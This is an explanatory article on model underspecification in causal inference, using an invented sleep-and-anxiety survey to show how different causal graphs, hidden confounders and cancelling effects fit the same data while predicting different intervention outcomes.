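# Model underspecification: why many causal models fit the same data and what this means for extrapolation

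## Causal models, joint distributions and extrapolation

Model underspecification occurs when several models fit the data and assumptions behind a problem but disagree on the question asked. In the best-known case, the models describe cause and effect. Observing a system shows how often things occur together, and very different causal models can produce the same frequencies. Choosing the wrong model does little harm while the system stays the same, because all of them predict the same observations. A wrong choice does harm when someone intervenes in the system or applies a prediction rule in a setting unlike the one that supplied the data.

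Economists have studied this problem since the 1940s under the name "identification". Philosophers of science discuss a broader version, the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Around 2020, machine-learning researchers began using "underspecification" for a related problem with trained predictors.

### One table, three causal models

Suppose that researchers put two yes/no questions to a very large number of adults. X is 1 for people who sleep badly and 0 for everyone else. Y is 1 for people who feel anxious and 0 for everyone else. The *joint distribution* of X and Y is the list of probabilities of all combinations of their values. In this invented example it looks like this:

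| | Y = 1 (anxious) | Y = 0 (not anxious) |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 (sleeps badly) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 0 (sleeps well) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each row and each column adds up to 0.5, so half the people sleep badly and half are anxious. Among the bad sleepers, the anxious share is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. This is P(Y=1 | X=1), the probability of anxiety given that a person turns out to sleep badly. The *support* is the set of input values that occur in the distribution. For predicting Y from X, the support contains both values of X, and both are common.

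Now suppose an airport plans night flights that will make everybody under the flight path sleep badly. No entry in the table gives the number of them who will be anxious, because the table describes people who slept well or badly for their own reasons, and the night flights would override those reasons.

An answer requires a *structural causal model*, which is a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise, together with a distribution for the noise. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out. A *causal graph* omits the equations and the noise distribution and shows only an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. An *intervention*, written do(X=1), sets X to 1 from outside by replacing the equation for X and leaving the others unchanged.

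That last clause makes an assumption that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call autonomy. They warn that it can fail in practice, for instance when giving a treatment also changes how patients behave. Night flights might well make people anxious through noise, regardless of how they sleep. Leaving that possibility aside, we can consider three models of the survey.

In one model, poor sleep (X) causes anxiety (Y). X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y equals X except when noise flips it, which happens with probability 0.2. The probability of (1,1) is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability of (1,0) is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. By symmetry, (0,0) has probability 0.4 and (0,1) has probability 0.1.

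Anxiety could just as well cause poor sleep. Swapping the roles of X and Y in the equations gives a model in which a fair coin decides Y, and X copies Y with the same rate of flips. This model produces the same four numbers.

Or perhaps neither sleep nor anxiety affects the other, and a hidden variable U, such as job strain, drives both. Three people in ten have a high-strain job, and all of them sleep badly and are anxious. Another three in ten have an easy job, and all of them sleep well and are not anxious. For the remaining four in ten, separate fair coin flips decide whether they sleep badly and whether they are anxious. The chance of (1,1) is then 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, and the chance of (1,0) is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so this model also fits the table exactly.

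The night flights set X to 1 for everyone, and the models no longer all predict the same share of anxious people. If poor sleep causes anxiety, Y still copies X, and 80% of people end up anxious. If anxiety causes poor sleep, the equation for Y does not contain X, so the share stays at 50%. If people's jobs are a hidden common cause of both, the flights don't change those jobs, so the share is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 50%.

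| Model | Causal graph | Fits the table? | P(Y=1) under do(X=1) | P(X=1) under do(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep causes anxiety | X → Y | exactly | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Anxiety causes poor sleep | Y → X | exactly | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hidden U causes both | X ← U → Y | exactly | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Models that produce the same joint distribution over the measured variables are *observationally equivalent*. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* with the correlation between storks and human birth rates across Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Without further assumptions, collecting more data on storks and births cannot distinguish between these explanations.

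More than three models fit the table. Suppose a hidden biased coin determines whether each person follows the equations of the poor-sleep model or the job-strain model. If a fraction p of people follow the poor-sleep equations, this mixed model still reproduces the table exactly, and the share of anxious people under do(X=1) is 0.8p + 0.5(1 − p). So for every value between 0.5 and 0.8, there is a model that fits the table and predicts that value. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) adds selection to the list of explanations. Two variables can also be associated because both affected who ended up in the sample.

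This problem extends beyond small examples. Different graphs can imply the same conditional independences, and such graphs belong to the same *Markov equivalence class*. The causal hierarchy theorem, from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020), establishes that for almost every structural causal model, observational data cannot answer every question about interventions.

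### Identification, sampling error and misspecification

Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define a quantity as identifiable if all observationally equivalent structures give it the same value. Similarly, a question is *identified* if every model compatible with the data and the stated assumptions implies the same answer. The same survey can therefore identify some questions but not others. In all the models above, the share of anxious people among those who happen to sleep badly is 0.8, but the share after the night flights varies across them.

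McCormick (2026), in *Position*, calls a question partially identified when the compatible models confine the answer to a bounded set. Someone who assumes that one of the three models or their blend is right can still tell the airport that the figure is between 50% and 80%, which may be enough to decide on.

Having too few respondents is a different problem. In a survey of 100 people, about 50 sleep badly, and the estimate of 0.8 has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of roughly 0.06. With a million people, the standard error falls to about 0.0006, but the gap between 0.8 and 0.5 stays the same.

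The economist Tjalling Koopmans made this distinction in 1949. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) recounts that he proposed imagining that the researcher knows the whole probability distribution, which no finite sample can supply, and then asking what remains uncertain. Any remaining uncertainty is a problem of identification. *A general theory of identification* (2020) describes statistical inference as concerning "how" to learn from data and identification as concerning "what" one can learn from it.

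*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that a larger sample does not help, because it brings more missing data as well as more observations. Each new respondent in the sleep survey adds one observation, their anxiety with the sleep they had, and one missing value, the anxiety they would have had with the other kind of sleep.

*Misspecification* means that none of the candidate models is right. An analyst who assumes that sleep and anxiety are unrelated must predict 0.25 in every cell, and more data will make the poor fit more obvious. But misspecification doesn't always produce a poor fit. If poor sleep causes anxiety, an analyst who considers only models in which anxiety causes poor sleep also has no right candidate, yet still fits the table perfectly.

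Underspecification can occur even when the model is correct. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by simulating an epidemic and fitting its early phase with the same model that generated it. The model divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. Its two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the data determine only that difference.

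An epidemic with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at the same rate, 0.2 per day, as one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. By the standard formula for this kind of epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues plotted two such fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude, and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure.

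Counts from later weeks would distinguish between the models, and so would a separate study of how long patients stay infectious. More careful counting in the same early weeks would not, because resolving non-identification requires a new kind of data.

### Three things called underspecification

The sleep survey is underspecified in the sense that several causal models fit the same joint distribution. Every value of X occurs often, and all the models give the same best prediction of Y from X, 0.8 for bad sleepers and 0.2 for good ones. They differ only in what they predict would happen if something changed.

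People also call a problem underspecified when several functions agree on the support and part ways outside it. Suppose the survey records hours of sleep, h, that everybody in it sleeps between 5 and 9 hours, and that the average anxiety score is exactly 10 − h. Then the function

f(h) = 10 − h + c · max(0, 5 − h)

fits perfectly for every number c, because the extra term is zero from 5 hours upwards. At 3 hours the function equals 7 + 2c, which can be anything. Knowing the direction of causation does not help. A sleep laboratory could prove that short nights cause anxiety and c would remain as free as before. McCormick states the general result: if the data occupy only part of the input space and the class of functions is rich, behaviour elsewhere is not identified without additional constraints.

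Machine-learning researchers mostly use "underspecification" in a third sense, for a property of a training procedure. D'Amour and colleagues define it for a pipeline that takes training data, picks a predictor from some class of functions, and checks it on test data from the same distribution. The pipeline usually picks by *empirical risk minimisation*, which means choosing the predictor with the lowest average error on the training data. It is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar test error. The one it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of risk prediction for prostate cancer, still uses the word in this sense.

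The same data can leave the causal model, the predictions for unseen cases and the result of training all undetermined. Let X be 1 for people who sleep badly and Z be 1 for people who drink coffee in the evening, and suppose that in a survey every evening coffee drinker sleeps badly and nobody else does. Anxiety might depend on sleep or on coffee, so two causal models fit. To predict the probability of anxiety, the rules "predict 0.8 if X = 1, otherwise 0.2" and "predict 0.8 if Z = 1, otherwise 0.2" give the same results for (X, Z) = (0,0) and (1,1), the only pairs in the survey. A training procedure can return either rule, or an average of the two, with the same test score. The two rules give different predictions for a person who drinks coffee in the evening and sleeps well.

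Functions that differ only outside the support have identical test error, so a pipeline that can reach more than one of them is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues link the failures they study to a lack of "positivity", the statisticians' term for the condition that every relevant combination of inputs has some chance of occurring. But a pipeline can also be underspecified when its predictors differ within the support, because they can score alike if they differ only on inputs that are rare but possible. A larger test set would then separate them.

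Causal ambiguity requires neither of the others, as the two-by-two table shows. McCormick places mechanisms upstream of the measured data, because they generate it, and predictors downstream, because they take it as input. A designer can make a pipeline return the same predictor every time by fixing the seed or always preferring the smallest coefficients, but doing so teaches us nothing about coffee or sleep.

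### Shifts inside the support and inputs outside it

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution a predictor was trained on and the one it is used on. Schölkopf and colleagues attribute every such shift to a change in at least one of the causal mechanisms that generate the data. An intervention like the night flights is then one of many kinds of shift. A new hospital or a change in people's habits can also shift the distribution without anyone intending it.

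The night flights produce only familiar inputs. Bad sleepers made up half the survey, and a predictor trained on it labels them anxious with 80% accuracy. After the flights begin, everyone sleeps badly, so the predictor labels everyone anxious. It is still right 80% of the time if poor sleep causes anxiety, but only 50% if anxiety causes poor sleep or job strain causes both. This shift is *inside the support* of the training data. A check for unusual inputs would not detect it, since each person individually looks like someone from the survey. Anticipating the failure requires knowing why poor sleep and anxiety went together in the survey.

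Predicting the anxiety of a person who sleeps 3 hours is a different problem, because the survey contains nobody like that. This is extrapolation in the ordinary sense, and it requires an assumption about the shape of the function, for example that the straight line continues. Schölkopf and colleagues write that causal relations amount to knowledge that holds beyond the support of the data. That seems right for the arrows, and for the claim that a mechanism stays the same when other parts of the system change. It is too strong if it includes numerical values, because an arrow from sleep to anxiety doesn't specify how anxious people become after 3 hours of sleep.

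With several inputs, it is easy to miss where the support ends. In the survey, many people drink coffee in the evening and many sleep soundly, but nobody does both. A drug that let coffee drinkers sleep soundly would therefore move all of them outside the support, even though each variable stayed within its usual range. McCormick argues that this is normal for data with very many variables, which occupy only a thin part of the space of possible combinations. Models that agree wherever the data lie can then diverge sharply after a modest shift.

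## Different causal graphs that imply the same distribution

Suppose the researchers in the sleep survey have measured every common cause, so they can discard the model that contains a hidden one. The other two models still fit the table but make different predictions about the night flights. Measuring a third variable can determine the direction of an arrow, depending on the shape of the graph.

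### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph limits the distributions that a system can produce. The direct causes of a variable are its *parents*. If no common cause is missing, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its parents:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. Solus (2026), in *Algebraic Implicitization Techniques in the Graphical Models Program*, proves that a distribution factorises according to a causal graph exactly when each variable, given its parents, is independent of all other variables that it does not directly or indirectly influence.

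Let W be 1 for people in the survey who have a backlog at work. A backlog may cause poor sleep (X), and poor sleep may make people fall behind, so the arrow between W and X could plausibly point either way. X can sit between W and anxiety (Y) in three ways.

In a *chain*, W → X → Y, a backlog (W) causes poor sleep (X), which causes anxiety (Y). Suppose a fair coin decides W, X copies W, and Y copies X, with noise flipping each copy with probability 0.2. Then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of people with a backlog are anxious, compared with 32% of people without one. But among people who sleep poorly, 80% are anxious whether or not they have a backlog. W and Y are therefore dependent, but independent given X.

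In a *fork*, W ← X → Y, poor sleep causes both the backlog and the anxiety. W and Y are dependent because they share a cause, but they are independent given X. The chain has the same pattern of dependence and independence.

A *collider*, W → X ← Y, behaves in the opposite way, because conditioning on X can make W and Y dependent. Suppose separate fair coins decide whether a person has a backlog (W) and whether they are anxious (Y), and the person sleeps badly (X) if either or both are true. In the whole population, W and Y are independent. But among bad sleepers, everyone without a backlog is anxious, because something must have kept them awake, while only half of those with a backlog are anxious.

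Larger graphs combine these three pieces. A path between two variables carries dependence unless a variable on it blocks it. The middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path if we condition on it. A collider blocks the path unless we condition on it or on something it influences. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are *d-separated*, and the graph implies that they are independent given the variables we conditioned on.

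Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, used Bayes' law to show that the chain, the fork and the reversed chain fit exactly the same distributions:

P(w) P(x|w) P(y|x) = P(x) P(w|x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y) P(w|x)

The first product is the factorisation for the chain, the second for the fork and the third for the reversed chain. All three graphs can therefore produce the backlog numbers above, yet they make different predictions about night flights that force everyone to sleep badly:

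| Graph | P(Y=1) under do(X=1) | P(W=1) under do(X=1) |
|---|---|---|
| W → X → Y | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| W ← X → Y | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| W ← X ← Y | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Setting X in an experiment would distinguish these three models. Verma and Pearl describe equivalent models as experimentally indistinguishable, but this is true only of observational studies.

The collider can't produce the backlog numbers because it makes W and Y independent. If the survey had shown that W and Y were independent in the whole population but dependent among bad sleepers, we could have inferred the collider and therefore the direction of both arrows.

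### Which arrows can turn around

Two variables are *adjacent* if an arrow joins them in either direction. A collider A → B ← C is *unshielded* if A and C are not adjacent. Verma and Pearl proved that two causal graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders.

Independences can reveal whether both conditions hold. Conditioning on the parents of two non-adjacent variables separates them, but no set of variables separates adjacent ones. When A and C are not adjacent but B is adjacent to both, every set that separates A from C excludes B if B is a collider and includes B otherwise. If A and C are adjacent, no set separates them, so this test cannot detect a shielded collider.

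Chickering (1995), in *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures*, gives a test for a single arrow. An arrow from A to B is *covered* if the parents of B are A together with all of A's own parents, and nothing else. Reversing one arrow gives an equivalent graph without loops exactly when that arrow is covered. The "if" part is Bayes' law again. Writing S for the shared parents,

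P(a | S) P(b | a, S) = P(b | S) P(a | b, S)

and no other factor changes.

In the chain W → X → Y, the arrow W → X is covered because W has no parents and X has only W. Reversing it gives the fork W ← X → Y, which has the same adjacencies and no collider. The arrow X → Y is not covered, because W is a parent of X but not of Y. Reversing it alone gives W → X ← Y, an unshielded collider that the chain lacks. Once W → X has been reversed, though, X has no parents, so X → Y is covered, and reversing it gives the reversed chain W ← X ← Y. Chickering proved that a series of covered reversals can turn any graph into any equivalent one, reversing exactly once each arrow on which the two disagree.

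A collider can also fix the direction of arrows outside it. Suppose W → X ← Y is the true graph and poor sleep (X) also causes mistakes at work (V). Reversing X → V would create new unshielded colliders at X, so this arrow has the same direction throughout the class. In an example from Solus with six variables and one unshielded collider, independences fix the direction of four arrows, and each remaining arrow can point either way.

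Chickering showed that equivalent graphs need the same number of parameters, so a preference for simple models can't distinguish between them. They therefore get the same score on every dataset under common criteria that reward fit and penalise complexity, such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria.

### The Gaussian case

The same ambiguity arises with continuous measurements. Let X be a score for sleep loss and Y a score for anxiety, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and consider two linear models with Gaussian noise:

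- Sleep loss causes anxiety: Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36 and is independent of X.
- Anxiety causes sleep loss: X = 0.8Y + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36 and is independent of Y.

In the first model the variance of Y is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. The second model is its mirror image, so both have the same covariance matrix:

| | X | Y |
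|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.8 | 1 |

Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the models are observationally equivalent. Among people who happen to have X = 2, the mean of Y is 1.6 in both models. But under do(X = 2), the mean of Y is 1.6 if sleep loss causes anxiety and 0 if anxiety causes sleep loss.

The unit variances only keep the arithmetic simple. The Gaussian noise matters more, because some methods can recover the causal direction when the noise is not Gaussian.

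With more variables, X can cause Y in two equivalent graphs but raise Y in one and lower it in the other. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, uses a standard rule for linear Gaussian models. If Y is not a parent of X, the effect of X on Y is the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and the parents of X. Equivalent graphs can give X different parents, and so require different regressions.

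Suppose that sleep loss X and backlog W both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that regressing anxiety on both gives

Y = −0.2X + 0.8W + noise

If the backlog (W) causes sleep loss (X) and both affect anxiety (Y), then W is a parent of X and the effect of X on Y is −0.2, so curing insomnia would increase anxiety. If sleep loss causes the backlog instead, X has no parents and its total effect is −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.2, so curing insomnia would reduce anxiety. The two graphs differ only in the direction of one covered arrow and fit the same data perfectly.

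### How many graphs share a class

With three variables it is possible to list every case. There are 25 graphs without loops, and they fall into 11 classes:

| Arrows | Graphs | Classes | Graphs in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 without a collider, 1 with one |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

When every pair of variables is adjacent, the graph has no unshielded colliders, so every ordering of the variables gives an equivalent graph. The equivalence class then contains n! graphs for n variables, the largest number possible. For ten variables, that is 3,628,800 graphs.

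Most Markov equivalence classes contain only a few graphs. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2001) reports a computer count of the classes for up to ten variables. The ratio of classes to graphs falls from 0.44 for three variables to 0.268 for ten, and it seems to approach about 0.267. At ten variables, the average class contains about 3.7 graphs, and roughly 27% of classes contain only one.

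That average gives every class equal weight. A graph drawn uniformly at random is more likely to come from a large class, so the expected size of its class is higher. With three variables, the average class has 25/11 ≈ 2.3 members, but a random graph's class has 79/25 ≈ 3.2 members on average. *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Schmid and Sly, 2022) proves that this second average also stays below a fixed constant, however many variables there are. It also proves that the ratio of classes to graphs converges to a positive number.

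These results may not carry over to real causal systems, which researchers usually expect to be much sparser than a typical graph. Nearly all graphs on many variables are dense. In a uniformly random graph on 100 variables, each variable is adjacent to about half of the others, and the many unshielded colliders fix most edge directions.

*Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) studies sparse random graphs, generated by including each possible arrow with a small probability p and discarding any graph with a loop. It proves that, with probability approaching 1 as the number of variables n grows, such a graph's Markov equivalence class contains at least 2^(c(1/p)/log²(1/p)) graphs, where c is a positive constant. If the average number of neighbours per variable stays fixed as n grows, p is proportional to 1/n, and this lower bound grows almost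 exponentially with n.

The proof by Jahn and colleagues counts arrows that can be reversed independently. If a variable A has no parents and is the only parent of B, the arrow A → B is covered, so it can be reversed. If A is also the only parent of C, either arrow can be reversed alone, but reversing both would create the unshielded collider B → A ← C. Jahn and colleagues avoid this by choosing arrows that share no endpoints, a set called a *matching*. Reversing one of them changes only the parents of its own two endpoints, so the others stay covered. With k such arrows there are 2ᵏ combinations of directions, each giving a different graph in the class, so twenty arrows give more than a million graphs. Sparse graphs contain many variables with no parents and many with just one, so large matchings exist.

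The argument works in graphs of any size, but the general guarantee is weak in practice. With the constants in the proof and p = 6/n, the proof guarantees a matching of at least one arrow only once the graph has roughly two million variables. Jahn and colleagues present their results as asymptotic and call for numerical studies of small graphs.

They prove exponential bounds for two other settings, with all graphs equally likely. If graphs may include hidden common causes, the expected class size is at least 2 to the power of a constant times n², and the independences may not even determine which variables are adjacent. Suppose A causes B, B causes C, and B and C also share a hidden cause. Adding a direct arrow from A to C then changes none of the independences. If graphs may contain feedback loops, the expected class size is at least 2 to the power n/12, because one can reverse a loop and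 redirect the arrows that enter it without changing any independence. Different loops can be reversed separately, like the arrows in a matching.

A particular question may have few possible answers even when the equivalence class is large. For example, if ten reversible arrows join ten separate pairs of variables, the class has 1,024 members, but any question about one pair has only two possible answers.

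### Faithfulness and effects that cancel

A causal graph implies certain independences. Inferring a graph from data requires reasoning in the other direction, from independences in the data to missing arrows. This relies on *faithfulness*, the assumption that the distribution contains no independences except those the graph implies.

Effects that cancel each other violate it. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a general recipe, which we can apply to sleep. Suppose that poor sleep makes people drink more coffee, that coffee makes them more alert, and that poor sleep also makes them less alert directly:

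coffee = 0.5 × sleep loss + noise

alertness = 0.6 × coffee − 0.3 × sleep loss + noise

The path through coffee contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the direct arrow contributes −0.3. Substituting the first equation into the second cancels the sleep loss terms, so sleep loss and alertness are independent even though two causal paths connect them.

An analyst who assumes faithfulness will conclude that sleep loss and alertness are not adjacent. Because the two become dependent given coffee, which is the pattern of an unshielded collider, the analyst will infer sleep loss → coffee ← alertness. This graph fits the distribution exactly, but it omits the arrow from sleep loss to alertness and reverses the one from coffee to alertness. It implies that banning coffee would leave alertness unchanged, but each unit of coffee actually raises alertness by 0.6. An experiment on sleep alone would not expose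 the error, because forcing people to sleep badly would leave their average alertness the same. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that cancellation also violates a version of faithfulness designed for interventions.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation requires a coincidence. If the coefficients come from a continuous distribution, the chance that the direct effect is exactly −0.3 is zero. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003) describes this as perhaps the strongest argument for the assumption. The argument is less convincing when something adjusts the coefficients so that they cancel, as when people deliberately drink just enough coffee to make up for a bad night's sleep.

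Near-cancellations are a problem even without such adjustment, because a finite sample may not distinguish a very weak dependence from none. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) simulated random graphs with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and looked for dependences that the graph allows but that are too weak to detect easily. It measured strength by partial correlation, the correlation that remains after adjusting for other variables. Among graphs with ten variables, each with about two neighbours, nearly all had at least one such dependence weaker than 0.1, about 90% had one weaker than 0.01, and about 70% had one weaker than 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes tens of thousands of observations. Keeping the coefficients away from zero made the problem less common in sparse graphs, but hardly helped in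 dense ones.

A weak arrow can matter even when it is unrelated to the effect under study. In the backlog example, where the effect of sleep loss on anxiety was either −0.2 or +0.2, suppose the researchers also measure street noise, which affects anxiety and backlogs only through sleep, if at all. If noise does disturb sleep, then noise and backlogs are dependent when sleep loss causes backlogs, but independent when backlogs cause sleep loss, because sleep loss is then an unshielded collider between them. The researchers can therefore learn the sign of the effect by measuring noise, provided that noise disturbs sleep.

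As the influence of noise approaches zero, the two graphs become harder to tell apart, but the values they imply still differ by 0.4. Zhao proved that in such cases a confidence interval that is reliable under both graphs cannot keep shrinking as the sample grows, because it must span both values. Researchers can still report two short intervals, one around each value.

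## Hidden causes and the limits of observation

The previous section compared graphs on the assumption that the researchers had measured every common cause. They can seldom be sure of that. Once we allow hidden causes, even a single graph whose arrows are all known can fit the same data with infinitely many different values for a causal effect.

### Either direction fits any two variables

The arrow between sleep and anxiety could point either way even if the table from the sleep survey were not symmetric. *Bivariate Causal Discovery and its Applications to Gene Expression and Imaging Data Analysis* (2018) proves that for every joint distribution of two real-valued variables X and Y, there is a function f and a noise variable N, independent of X, such that Y = f(X, N).

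The construction begins with the conditional distribution function F(y | x) = P(Y ≤ y | X = x), the share of people with X = x whose Y is at most y. Its inverse turns a number n between 0 and 1 back into a value of Y:

f(x, n) = the smallest y for which F(y | x) ≥ n

If we draw N uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of X, and set Y = f(X, N), then for a given x, Y is at most y exactly when N is at most F(y | x). This happens with probability F(y | x), so Y has the right distribution at every x, and the model reproduces the joint distribution. We can think of N as a person's rank among people who sleep equally well.

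In the sleep survey, 20% of bad sleepers and 80% of good sleepers are calm. The construction therefore makes a bad sleeper anxious when N is above 0.2 and a good sleeper anxious when N is above 0.8.

The same recipe works with X and Y exchanged, as *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* points out, but the resulting function may look odd. Suppose half of all people sleep badly, which adds exactly one point to their anxiety score, and the rest of everyone's score is noise spread evenly between −1 and 1. The reverse model, in which anxiety affects sleep, fits perfectly, but in it everyone with a score below 0 sleeps well, everyone with a score above 1 sleeps badly, and a fair coin toss decides for everyone in between. Some methods count such oddness as evidence against a causal direction, but they need an assumption about which mechanisms are plausible.

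### A hidden cause leaves the size of an effect open

Suppose we somehow know that anxiety does not cause sleep loss. Take the Gaussian scores from the previous section, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let a hidden variable U (job strain, say, also with variance 1) affect both:

X = aU + noise

Y = bX + cU + noise

The two noise terms are Gaussian and independent of each other and of U. The causal effect of X on Y is b, because intervening to raise everyone's X by one unit raises the mean of Y by b.

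The model has to match two variances and a covariance. For X to have variance 1, its noise must have variance 1 − a², so a lies between −1 and 1. The covariance of X and Y is b + ac, so ac must equal 0.8 − b. For Y to have variance 1, its noise must have variance

(0.8 − b)² + 0.36 − c²

and this must not be negative. Pick any b and set c = (0.8 − b)/a. If a is close enough to 1, c² exceeds (0.8 − b)² by less than 0.36, and the condition holds. Every real number b therefore fits. With a = 0.96, for example:

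| b | c | Variance of the noise in Y | Mean of Y under do(X = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.875 | 0.084 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.306 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.360 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −1.25 | 0.238 | 4 |

All four rows produce the same Gaussian distribution of X and Y, down to the last decimal.

Extreme effects do require a powerful hidden cause. U accounts for a share a² of the variance in sleep loss, and solving the condition above for b gives

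|b − 0.8| ≤ 0.6 · |a| / √(1 − a²)

If job strain accounts for at most half of the variance in sleep loss, b must lie between 0.2 and 1.4. For b to be zero, job strain would have to account for at least 64%. A researcher who knows something about job strain may find that implausible and conclude that sleep loss does raise anxiety. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, recommend this kind of reasoning, called sensitivity analysis, when a hidden cause is a concern and randomisation is infeasible. Sensitivity analysis doesn't identify b, but it shows how strong a confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

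### Bounds for yes/no variables

With yes/no variables, the data alone impose some limits. Consider the night flights again. Half of the people in the survey sleep badly already, so the flights change nothing for them, and 80% of them are anxious. That makes 0.4 of the whole population. The survey shows the other half only after good nights. Let q be the share of them who would be anxious after a bad one. Then

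P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.4 + 0.5q

The survey gives no information about q, so the answer can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. A hidden cause can produce any value in that range if it determines both how a person usually sleeps and how that person would react to each kind of night.

This range is wider than the 50% to 80% that the three models in the first section and their blends allow. At the lower end, if everyone who normally sleeps well had bad nights, none of them would be anxious, not even the 20% who are anxious now. At the upper end, all of them would be anxious.

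The same reasoning gives a general rule:

P(X=x, Y=y) ≤ P(Y=y | do(X=x)) ≤ P(X=x, Y=y) + P(X≠x)

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) notes that these inequalities hold in every structural causal model with yes/no variables. For good sleep, the inequalities give a range from 0.1 to 0.6. The effect of poor sleep, meaning the difference between the two interventions, is then between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

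This last range always has a width of exactly 1, because the two unseen groups together make up the whole population. It runs from minus the share of people whose X and Y differ to the share whose X and Y agree, so it always contains zero. Even if X and Y agree for everyone, the range is 0 to 1. A survey of two yes/no variables can therefore rule out some large effects, but without further assumptions it can never establish that there is any effect.

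The Gaussian example had no such limits, for two reasons. First, an anxiety score can be any number, unlike a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. Second, virtually nobody has a sleep-loss score of exactly 2, so setting X = 2 gives almost everyone a score they were not observed to have.

### A drug that looks helpful

Some causal questions require more from the data than others. Bareinboim and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, arrange them in three layers. Layer 1 (association, or "seeing") covers how likely Y is among people who happen to have X = x. Layer 2 (intervention, or "doing") covers how likely Y would be if we set X to x. Layer 3 (counterfactual, or "imagining") covers what would have happened to the same people under a different X, given what actually happened to them.

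Their main example is a disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance that nobody can measure directly. Of the resistant patients, 95% have hypertension, and none of the others do. Doctors give a certain drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of those without it. This leads to the following figures:

| | Share of patients | Share given the drug | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
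|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 25% | 86% | 100% | 70% |
| Not resistant | 75% | 10% | 0% | 30% |

The drug appears to work if you look only at hospital records. Resistant patients who get the drug make up 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.215 of all patients, and non-resistant patients who get it make up 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075. All of the first group survive and none of the second, so survival with the drug is 0.215/0.290, or 74%. Among patients who don't get it, survival is 32%.

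If everyone got the drug, only the resistant quarter would survive, so survival under do(drug) is 25%. If nobody got it, survival would be 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 40%. The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly give it to patients who were likely to live anyway.

The third layer concerns what would have happened to particular patients under the other treatment. Among those who went without the drug and died, about 2% were resistant, so the drug would not have saved the other 98%. Among those who went without it and survived, about 89% would have died if they had taken it. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the doctors knew what they were doing. The totals support this, since 44% of patients survive under the doctors' actual practice, more than if everyone or no one had taken the drug.

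A randomised trial would give the figures of 25% and 40%, but it would not by itself be enough to answer the third kind of question. Wu and Wang explain why in terms of *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is what would happen to a person with the treatment, and Y(0) is what would happen without it. A trial can show how common each value of Y(1) is and how common each value of Y(0) is, but not which values occur together in the same person, because nobody both receives the treatment and goes without it.

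The sleep survey has the same gap, even if poor sleep causes anxiety and there is no hidden common cause. In the first section's model, anxiety copies poor sleep except when noise flips it, so everyone who sleeps badly and is anxious would be calm after a good night. In the rank model from the start of this section, only 75% of them would be, because anyone with N above 0.8 is anxious either way. Both models match the survey and predict the same result for any trial, with 80% anxious after bad nights and 20% after good ones.

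### The causal hierarchy theorem

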